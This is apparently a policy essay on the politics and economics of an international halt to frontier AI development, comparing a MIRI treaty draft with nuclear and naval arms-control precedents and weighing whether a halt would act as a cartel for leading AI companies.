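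The US nuclear laboratories show how a well-funded owner can keep know-how from decaying. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but the laboratories have since refurbished and recertified major warhead types, according to the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban. This shows that they can maintain old designs, but not whether they could still produce a reliable new one.

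### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the closest precedent for halting new development while leaving existing systems in place. It bans nuclear explosions but lets the nuclear powers keep their weapons, laboratories and test records. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests by then, more than all other countries combined. Russia had carried out 715 and China 45.

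India had proposed a test ban four decades earlier, but it objected to this one. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told negotiators in January 1996 that the nuclear powers had tested extensively in the meantime. She wanted a treaty with no loophole for the "continued development and refinement of nuclear weapons", with or without explosions (United Nations, *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). India wanted to delete the word "explosion" from the ban so that it would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulation, according to Outlook India. In August India repeated its other main condition, that the treaty be linked to the elimination of all nuclear weapons within a fixed time (United Nations, 1996).

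The nuclear powers accepted neither demand. In September India said it would not sign, and complained that the text allowed non-explosive testing and set no date for disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996).

The MIRI draft would address India's first complaint better than the test ban did, because it restricts research as well as training. It would not address the second, because the owners of the most capable models would keep them with no date for giving them up. A follower could therefore still raise the second complaint against an AI halt, but the first would be weaker.

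Some Americans recommended the test ban for the same reason India opposed it. John Holum, the director of the US arms control agency, testified in 1998 that the ban would effectively freeze all five declared nuclear powers at their current level and that the United States could "reap maximum security benefits from such a freeze" (U.S. Senate, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1998). He said the United States was aiming for computers 14 to 50 times as powerful as those under discussion for Russia and China, and could check their results against data from over a thousand tests. Even so, he expected the computers only to validate existing designs, not to produce new ones.

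The argument came up repeatedly. NIAS's *India and the CTBT negotiations*, a participant's account from an Indian research institute, recalls Holum saying privately that the American aim was to constrain Russia and China. *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake* (2022) describes locking in an American testing advantage as a standing Democratic argument for the treaty, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, still says a permanent ban would bring an "enormous advantage". The Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its weapons reliable without tests.

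The treaty has never come into force, but nearly every country has acted as though it had. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, six times, have tested since. National Security Journal's *Will the U.S. Restart Nuclear Tests?* reports that President Trump called in October 2025 for the United States to resume testing. At about that time, the Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* noted that more than eight years had passed since the last known test.

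The gap in nuclear testing experience barely changed, and China still has 45 tests to America's 1,030. Countries also rushed to test before the deadline, as critics of an AI halt would predict. France finished a final series of tests in January 1996, and China tested until that July.

India's experience is the best evidence that such a freeze can hold a follower back. In 1998 it announced that it had tested a thermonuclear weapon, the most powerful kind. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said the device had fallen well short of its intended yield. The government denied this, but India has observed its own testing moratorium since 1998, so it has not been able to settle the question with another test. The United States settled such questions about its own weapons decades ago.

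The American stockpile fell from about 11,000 warheads in the mid-1990s to about 3,700, while China's grew from a couple of hundred to about 600 by 2025, which cut the American lead from roughly fifty to one to about six to one. This happened because the United States reduced its arsenal after the Cold War and China later decided to build more warheads, not because of the test ban. China could expand because it had finished testing designs that worked. India could also build more weapons, but with less certainty about its most powerful design. A follower that has mastered the essential technology when development stops can still close much of the gap by producing more of what it has, but one that hasn't may be unable to resolve its doubts about the technology while the ban lasts.

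## Who writes the rules

India's dispute over the nuclear test ban was largely about wording, in particular whether the ban should cover more than explosions. The drafters of an AI halt would face similar choices, and their wording could favour one side without naming any company or country.

| Choice | Setting that favours leaders | Setting that favours followers |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the cap | Below the leaders' existing models | At or above the level of the leaders' best model |
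| Exemption for existing models | Owners keep every model they have | Owners retire every model above the cap |
| Exempt projects | Projects that the leading states approve | A shared project open to all members |
| Permitted uses | Selling existing models | Small training runs and adapting open-weight models |
| Inspectors | Sent by the leading states | Drawn from all members |
| End of the halt | Leading states decide | The cap rises on a fixed schedule |

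The MIRI draft has settings from both columns.

### The cap and its exemptions

A cap below the leaders' existing models stops followers from matching them, and because the MIRI cap counts operations, a developer with better methods can also train a better model under it. At the threefold yearly rate of improvement, a follower whose methods were six months behind would need 10^24 FLOP to train a model that the leader could train with about 6 × 10^23. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Their list of approved techniques would remove some of the leader's advantage, because the leader would have to disclose a secret method or do without it.

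A definition can also favour one side. The draft counts an 8-bit operation in full, although an AI chip can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic to stretch a limited supply of chips, as DeepSeek did, would get no discount for the lower precision.

The exemption for existing models seems to cover only finished ones. The draft sets a lower limit on further training of older models, so a company halfway through a run of 10^26 FLOP would apparently have to stop. A rival that had finished a similar run the week before would keep its model.

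The director-general of the technical body would decide which kinds of work were safe enough to be exempt from the cap. The United States and China would jointly appoint the director-general for a four-year term and could dismiss them early. Each country could also veto an exemption. Either government could therefore stop a Brazilian hospital group from training a large medical model. An American company would face the same two vetoes, but its own government would hold one of them.

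The most valuable exemption would go to a joint international AI project, which Scher and colleagues list among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke's July 2026 paper on how such agreements might end, assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the old limits. The project would then become the new leader, and the states that hosted and staffed it would learn the most. If the treaty required a particular state to take part before the halt could end, that state could prolong the halt by staying out.

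### Inspectors and judges

American and Chinese inspectors would approve the larger training runs in every member country, and the technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered. A French or Indian developer would therefore show its training code and data to officials from the two countries with the strongest competitors, while its own government would have no equivalent right to see those competitors' code and data.

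Scher and colleagues say they modelled the council on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. That board has 35 members from every region, and none has a veto. The MIRI council would start with two members, the United States and China, and every active decision would need both to agree. Each could therefore block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

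The draft limits these powers. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and each country could reject individual inspectors. But sensitive sites, such as military data centres, might be less open to foreign inspectors, and the states with the most AI have the most such sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find this unfair.

The reasons given for the draft's two-member council are that neither the United States nor China would trust an agreement it could not check for itself, and that a small council can act quickly. The council is also generous to China, which would have the same vote as the United States despite trailing it in models and chips. The draft therefore strengthens the nearest follower and leaves other countries with little say. The alternative treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would spread power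 more widely through a 15-member council.

### A leading company's draft

Scher and colleagues work for a non-profit that sells no models. Anthropic, which does, has been showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would set the conditions under which the American government could stop a particular model, but it would not halt development. It is the best available example of a stopping rule written by a leading company.

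The AI safety bill that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

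A high bar for blocking models helps leaders most, because the most capable models are the most likely to be dangerous. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft bill would also require a court to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. That harm grows with the number of customers, so a court would find it harder to block a model with hundreds of millions of users than an equally dangerous one from a start-up. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

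The bill would override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim writes that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules. The government could not use this bill to order a halt, because a halt stops training before anyone knows whether the next model is dangerous.

Despite the charge of regulatory capture, the draft would not burden smaller rivals with costly rules. Its evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. That would suit small developers as well as large ones. Exempting small companies altogether would favour followers more. The Great American AI Act, a draft from the House of Representatives, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26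 operations and adds a revenue threshold for developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Anthropic seems to have mainly wanted to protect itself from the government, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Hashim makes the same argument, and considers Anthropic's draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators. But he thinks the draft has better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

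Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's pacing plan were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, because a company that circulates a bill is normally understood to be asking for what is in it. The first text lawmakers received from Anthropic protected its models and left out limits on how fast it could develop them.

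### When the halt ends

Finke examined eight international agreements, including nuclear, biological and environmental ones, and found that none set conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with states that want to leave early. He recommends that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

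Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a disagreement prolongs the halt, because the United States and China must both agree to relax it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for doing so, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but leave the details open. World leaders could add others, such as a solution to unemployment.

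The rule for what happens if talks deadlock affects who is ahead at the end. If the halt continues, companies that kept models above the cap keep their advantage, and their government has little reason to compromise. If the halt ends, the state with the most chips can let the talks fail, because it would gain most from an open race. The United States could therefore use the approaching deadline to get conditions it liked. Companies would also prepare for an expiry date by stockpiling chips and data, which would favour the richest. A cap that rose in scheduled steps would weaken both the leverage from a deadline and the incentive to stockpile, but the cap would rise whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems.

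Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to meet the conditions for relaxing the agreement without regard to the purpose of those conditions, and that others might try to keep the agreement in force after AI had become safe. For example, if the agreement could be relaxed only after AI had caused no serious incidents for some time, someone could prolong it by causing an incident. A company making good profits from its old models could be among those trying to prolong it.

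Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the rule is meant to give members enough time to keep their lead over the outsider.

A longer notice period protects the member with the better model. Gan calculates that, two years into a mutual pause, a follower that had learned mostly by copying would need 5.74 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it gave four months' notice and respected the limits until the notice expired, it would catch up nearly ten months after announcing its withdrawal. A follower that did not depend on copying could do so in less than six months. The right to leave most benefits the state that expects to win the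 race afterwards, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

### A date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, gave the countries that already led in nuclear weapons a separate legal status. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb a little over two years before the cut-off. Any other country could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which meant admitting IAEA inspectors and promising never to acquire the bomb.

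The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. That date had already passed when American and Soviet negotiators presented their joint draft in August 1967, so no country could rush to qualify, as France and China later rushed to finish testing before the 1996 test ban. An AI halt could likewise exempt only models that existed on a date before the talks became public. Leading companies would keep their older models, but a model trained at the last minute would not be exempt.

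More than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the same five countries are the only legal nuclear-weapon states, and each can block any amendment. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear state. India and Pakistan tested weapons without joining, and Israel, which also stayed out, is widely believed to have them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb, but many members do not recognise the withdrawal.

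Four countries have obtained nuclear weapons without being recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are now nine. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme account for part of the difference, but the treaty probably helped keep dozens of capable countries without the bomb. Compared with having no treaty, it locked in the lead of the countries that already had the bomb. Most of the countries it held back still thought they were better off, because it held back their neighbours too.

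Non-nuclear states also bargained over the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they joined it. The August 1967 draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. They insisted on a stronger commitment, and Article VI of the final treaty requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not American companies, so President Johnson offered to admit inspectors to American civilian plants as well. Italy and West Germany objected to a permanent commitment, and the negotiators agreed that the members would meet after 25 years to decide how long to extend the treaty.

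That meeting, in 1995, was the non-nuclear states' best chance to demand more. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for a stronger review process and promises that included a test ban by 1996. The test ban treaty was ready on time. Article VI set no deadline for disarmament, and the five nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. Because the extension is permanent, the other members can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

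### A ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the ranking of its five signatories' navies. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted a 5:5:3 ratio for the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), with eventual limits of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. The five also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

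Japan remained behind the United States, but the United States gave up more. Congress had authorised 16 capital ships in 1916, but under the treaty the navy finished only three, converted two into aircraft carriers and abandoned the rest. The table compares the fleets the two countries kept with the fleets they would have had if they had also finished the new ships they had begun, in thousands of tons, rounded to the nearest ten thousand tons.

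| | Capital ships kept | New ships given up | Total with the new ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 530 | 550 | 1,080 |
| Japan | 300 | 260 | 560 |
| American lead | 230 | 290 | 520 |

Finishing the ships would have more than doubled the American lead over Japan in tonnage, but raised the ratio between the two fleets only from about 1.8 to 1.9. Britain, which kept about 580,000 tons and had ordered four more large ships, would also have fallen behind. The naval freeze therefore held back a leader that was about to accelerate. These figures probably overstate what the United States would have built, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the programme. But Japan was already spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would lose a building race to a much richer country.

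The negotiators also argued over which ships were already finished. The United States wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, while Japan insisted it was complete and refused to give it up. Japan kept the ship, and in exchange the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. An AI halt could produce a similar dispute over a model still in training, and an exception for one follower might again lead to exceptions for the leaders.

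Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew that Japan would settle for the lower figure. In return, Japan still got a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it harder for either country to fight near Japan. France refused to limit submarines, and the treaty set no total tonnage for cruisers. Competition moved to these ships, much as AI companies under a cap on training would compete in whatever the rules still allowed.

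The ratio lasted less than 15 years. In 1930 Japan got better terms for smaller warships and equality in submarines, but many of its officers considered any ratio below equality an insult. By 1934 Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a common cap. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In the war that followed, the United States built warships far faster than Japan could.

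Finke still thinks the treaty worked relatively well, and he would leave out his withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. The treaty's history suggests that a follower may accept a fixed lower rank if it would otherwise fall further behind, but probably not permanently.

### What followers can demand

Critics are right that the first members shape the rules. The NPT's cutoff date, the naval ratio and the two vetoes in the MIRI draft all suit the states that were ahead at the time of drafting. But the leaders made concessions to get agreement, and they made the largest ones to the countries that could have undermined it. Japan could have kept building battleships. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, so the NPT would have meant much less without them.

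China gets a vote in the MIRI draft for the same reason, since it could soon catch up if the United States paused alone. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between just the two countries would last longer than that, but the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A country with a promising AI company therefore has something to bargain with. So do the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose factories make the equipment, memory and processors for most AI chips, because inspectors could not track new chips without their help. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to negotiate seats on the council according to their strength. Taiwan might still not get a seat, because Scher and colleagues propose that it follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the NPT.

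States that neither develop frontier AI nor supply the chip industry would have much less influence, since the coalition could deny them both chips and AI models. India refused to join the NPT, and after its first nuclear test in 1974, other countries restricted their nuclear trade with it for more than three decades. In 2008 the supplier countries made an exception for India, which now has both nuclear weapons and nuclear imports. A country that refused an AI halt might not be able to wait that long, because AI chips last only a few years and it could not make its own.

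Followers have done better with concessions that took effect at once than with promises about the future. The United States and Britain kept to the limits on Pacific fortifications for as long as the naval treaty lasted, but the NPT's members are still waiting for the disarmament that Article VI envisages. A country negotiating an AI halt would therefore do well to ask for a seat on the council, the right to buy chips, equal access to the leaders' models and scheduled increases in the cap. The MIRI draft gives members the right to buy chips, but offers at most the possibility of the other three.

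## Whether halting companies would earn a cartel's profit

Critics of the leading AI companies say that a halt is a cartel, in which rivals agree to restrict what they offer in order to earn rents, meaning income above what they would earn under free competition. Most cartels restrict quantity or fix prices. An AI halt would restrict product improvement, which could earn the companies rents in much the same way.

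### What a cartel needs

Competition normally keeps profits down, because a seller that charges far more than its costs loses customers to one that charges less or offers something better. AI companies compete largely by offering better models, so they spend enormous sums developing them. If they all stopped at once, each would keep roughly the same customers and save most of that money. A company that stopped alone would gradually lose its customers to those that continued.

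A cartel therefore needs an agreement, and it needs a way to catch and punish members who cheat. Suppose *n* companies share a cartel profit of Π equally in each period, where a period is the time it takes to detect cheating. A company that secretly offers a better product earns the whole of Π for one period, and then the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything. Let *d* be what a dollar earned one period from now is worth today. Loyalty is worth (Π/n)/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth Π, so loyalty pays if

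d ≥ 1 − 1/n

For a cartel of two companies to hold, d, the value today of a dollar received when cheating would be discovered, must be at least 0.5. For five companies, it must be at least 0.8. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, a cartel of five holds when cheating is discovered within two years (d is 0.81) and fails when discovery takes three (0.73). An AI cartel would be harder to hold together than this, because a developer that had secretly trained a better model would probably keep its lead after the others found out.

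High profits also attract new sellers, so a cartel has to keep them out. After OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, pushed up prices in the 1970s, producers in places like the North Sea expanded. OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third by 1985.

A government can limit competition in an industry as a cartel would, even when it means to restrain the industry. In 1969 the American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The companies' advertising spending fell by about 30% that year, and later studies found that their profits rose. Each company had been advertising largely to keep its smokers from switching to rivals. The ban also removed the quickest way to make a new brand known.

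Under the slowdown that AI executives discussed in September 2026, outside evaluators could report a company that broke its word but could not punish it, and nothing bound Chinese developers or start-ups. The MIRI draft has everything a cartel needs, because it would bind its members by treaty, send inspectors to catch cheats, and stop newcomers from training anything as good as the best closed models. It would therefore make a stronger cartel than anything the companies have proposed, even though the people who designed it have no models to sell.

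### What a halt is worth to one company

A hypothetical company has revenue of 100 a year. It spends 40 on serving customers and 80 on developing its next model, so it loses 20. A halt cuts its development spending to 10, which pays for upkeep and safety work. The table compares a halt that keeps newcomers out with a common cap that followers reach, after which the price halves and sales volume stays the same.

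| | Racing | Halt without newcomers | Halt, followers reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Serving cost | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Development cost | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit | −20 | 50 | 0 |

The difference of 50 between the two halts is the rent. A lower price would probably bring in more customers, but if halving the price doubled the volume, profit would rise only from 0 to 10.

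A single year's accounts make a halt look better than it is, because the company is losing 20 now in the hope of earning more from its next model. Suppose that if it keeps racing, it has an even chance of building the best model next year. Its margin over serving costs would rise from 60 to 180 if it succeeded and fall to 20 if a rival did. The average margin is 100, so after spending 80 on development the company can expect a profit of 20. Under a halt without newcomers, its margin would fall from 60 to 50, because some customers would have bought only a better model. After spending 10 on development, it would earn 40, which is 20 more than it could expect from racing.

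| Part | Effect on yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Development spending saved | +70 |
| Margin kept because rivals stop improving | +20 |
| Sales lost because its own product stops improving | −10 |
| Next generation forgone | −60 |
| Total | +20 |

The total depends heavily on the company's chance of winning. With an 80% chance, racing brings an expected profit of 68, and the halt leaves the company 28 worse off. With a 20% chance, racing brings an expected loss of 28, and the halt leaves it 68 better off. The company does better under the halt if its chance of winning is below about 63%. If followers reach the cap and halve the price, the company roughly breaks even under the halt, so it does better by racing unless its chance of winning is below about 36%. A halt would therefore be most valuable to an established company that expected to lose the race, provided the rules kept newcomers out.

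### What the accounts show

The best figures on development spending are for OpenAI. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $4.3 billion and spent $6.7 billion on research and development, according to The Information. That is $156 for every $100 of revenue, nearly twice the figure in the example. In all of 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts the loss at about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. Spending exceeded revenue by only $21 billion, so much of the loss must have come from something other than running the business. In the first half of 2025, more than half of OpenAI's net loss came from revaluing investors' rights to convert their stakes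 into shares.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, about five times revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). These figures probably cover the first half of 2026, because Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter alone, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The same report gives a positive adjusted operating income for that quarter, so Anthropic could hardly have lost $80.7 billion on its operations in the same half-year. Most of this loss, too, is probably a revaluation of investors' stakes, which makes it almost useless for estimating what Anthropic spends on development.

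OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*, 2026). The table puts the two companies on the scale of the example. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure counts all spending, while the others leave out some items.

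| | Revenue | Costs for every 100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | 262 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | 209 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | over $11.5 billion | below 100 |
| The example | 100 | 120 |

If half of each company's costs went on development, as about half of OpenAI's compute did in 2025, stopping all development would have saved OpenAI about $10.5 billion in the third quarter, roughly eliminating its loss. Anthropic would have saved nearly $6 billion a quarter, almost all of it profit. So a halt might end OpenAI's losses and make Anthropic very profitable, at least until prices fell.

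The investor Albert Wenger thinks a slowdown would benefit all the companies financially. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on his blog Continuations, he proposes that the United States and China limit the electrical capacity of new data centres. He argues that models are already far more capable than most businesses can use, so each further round of spending brings smaller gains. He thinks a joint slowdown would give revenue time to catch up. Trump predicts the opposite. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

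Either could be right, depending on prices and on contracts already signed. A company that has promised to rent data centres for years must keep paying for them when training stops. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If the company in the example could cut development costs only from 80 to 50, it would still earn 10 under a halt without newcomers. If followers also reached the cap and the price halved, it would lose 40, twice as much as it lost while racing. Subletting its spare chips would recover only some of the loss, since a halt would push rental prices down. A halt that lets followers catch up quickly would answer the cartel charge, but it is also the kind most likely to bankrupt a leading company.

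### The defence that companies give up development too

Every cartel's members give something up, so supporters of a halt are wrong to argue, as some do, that it can't be a cartel because the companies would be giving up their own progress. An OPEC country leaves oil in the ground that it could have sold at a profit because the higher price on the rest more than makes up for it. An AI company that stops developing has a defence only if the progress it gives up is worth more than what it saves by stopping.

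For the leaders, it may well be. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. If a halt had let it keep half of that revenue as profit, as in the example without newcomers, it would have earned $23.5 billion a year. At 20 times yearly profit, a fairly normal price for a large company that isn't growing fast, it would have been worth $470 billion, so about half of the valuation was for growth. Some of this growth could come during a halt, as more businesses adopted the existing models, but revenue would have had to roughly double, to about $97 billion, to justify the valuation.

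Wenger himself expects a slowdown to set off a fall in the stock market, though he thinks a managed fall now is better than an uncontrolled one later. If investors expected a halt to bring AI companies a cartel's profit, those companies' shares should rise on the news. But the fall could be concentrated among chipmakers and data-centre builders, so it would be only weak evidence against a cartel's profit.

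A company also gives up little by halting if it is running out of money or expects a rival to overtake it. The defence is therefore more convincing from Anthropic in 2026 than it would be from a trailing company, and it would weaken for any company whose progress was slowing anyway.

### Two cartels of carmakers

Rivals have colluded to hold back technology before. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete over smog-reducing equipment. The companies shared their patents, agreed to publicise discoveries jointly, and agreed on when to fit new devices. According to the government, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, when they could have done so a year earlier. California then approved devices made by independent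 firms, which triggered a requirement for the 1966 models, and the carmakers found they could meet it with their own equipment.

The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. They promised not to collude over pollution equipment and to license the shared patents for free. Their original agreement had worked while the carmakers were the only credible source of the technology, and it failed once outsiders could supply it.

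From 2009 to 2014, engineers from Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and told one another how much fluid their cars would use, so each company knew that the others would not clean the exhaust better than the law required. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel. It accepted that some of the cooperation was lawful, such as a common design for the nozzle used to fill the tank.

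Both groups of carmakers held back something that would have protected the public, whereas an AI halt would hold back something that supposedly endangers it. A closer comparison would be an agreement among carmakers to stop building faster cars, which would have given drivers worse cars for their money but might have made pedestrians safer. Economists have long known that restricting a harmful product can do some accidental good. Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend, because a monopolist uses up a scarce resource more slowly than competing firms would.

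The companies would earn the same rents whether or not the danger was real, but the public would get something in return only if it was. Suppose the rents came to $100 billion a year, less than 0.1% of the world's output. Someone who thinks a halt would reduce the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by even a tenth of a percentage point each year would consider that a small price, while someone who sees no danger would think the public was paying for nothing. On either view, the main drawback of a halt is probably the delay to the benefits of better AI, not the rents.

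The car cases do apply directly to safety measures. Amodei's plan includes common safety standards for the leading companies, and a common standard can become the most that any of them does. If each company knew that its rivals would run only the agreed tests, none would have a commercial reason to run better ones, just as the German carmakers had no reason to fit bigger AdBlue tanks. Companies could reduce this risk by setting only minimum standards, publishing them, and not telling one another about their plans for future products.

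### The class action and the waiver

Four consumers filed an antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on 18 September 2026. It alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss).

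The plaintiffs argue that subscribers will get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve more slowly than they would under competition. They object to private agreements between companies, not to a company slowing down by itself, lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. On their view, Anthropic's six-week training delay is lawful because it chose the delay alone. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

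The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other executives' approving replies that day as acceptance. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, according to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

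An agreement can be unlawful even if companies negotiate it in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell the company's main rival his terms for ending a price war.

The plaintiffs' harder task is to show what the AI companies agreed to. Altman matched a commitment to admit outside evaluators, which would not by itself slow development. The plan left limits on the rate of progress to a later step, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Lehane's remark is the most damaging evidence, because companies that met for weeks could have agreed to more than their executives announced. To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their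 chatbots would have been without the agreement.

The case is still only a proposed class action, and courts usually take months to decide whether a complaint like this can go ahead, so a ruling on the merits is unlikely before 2027.

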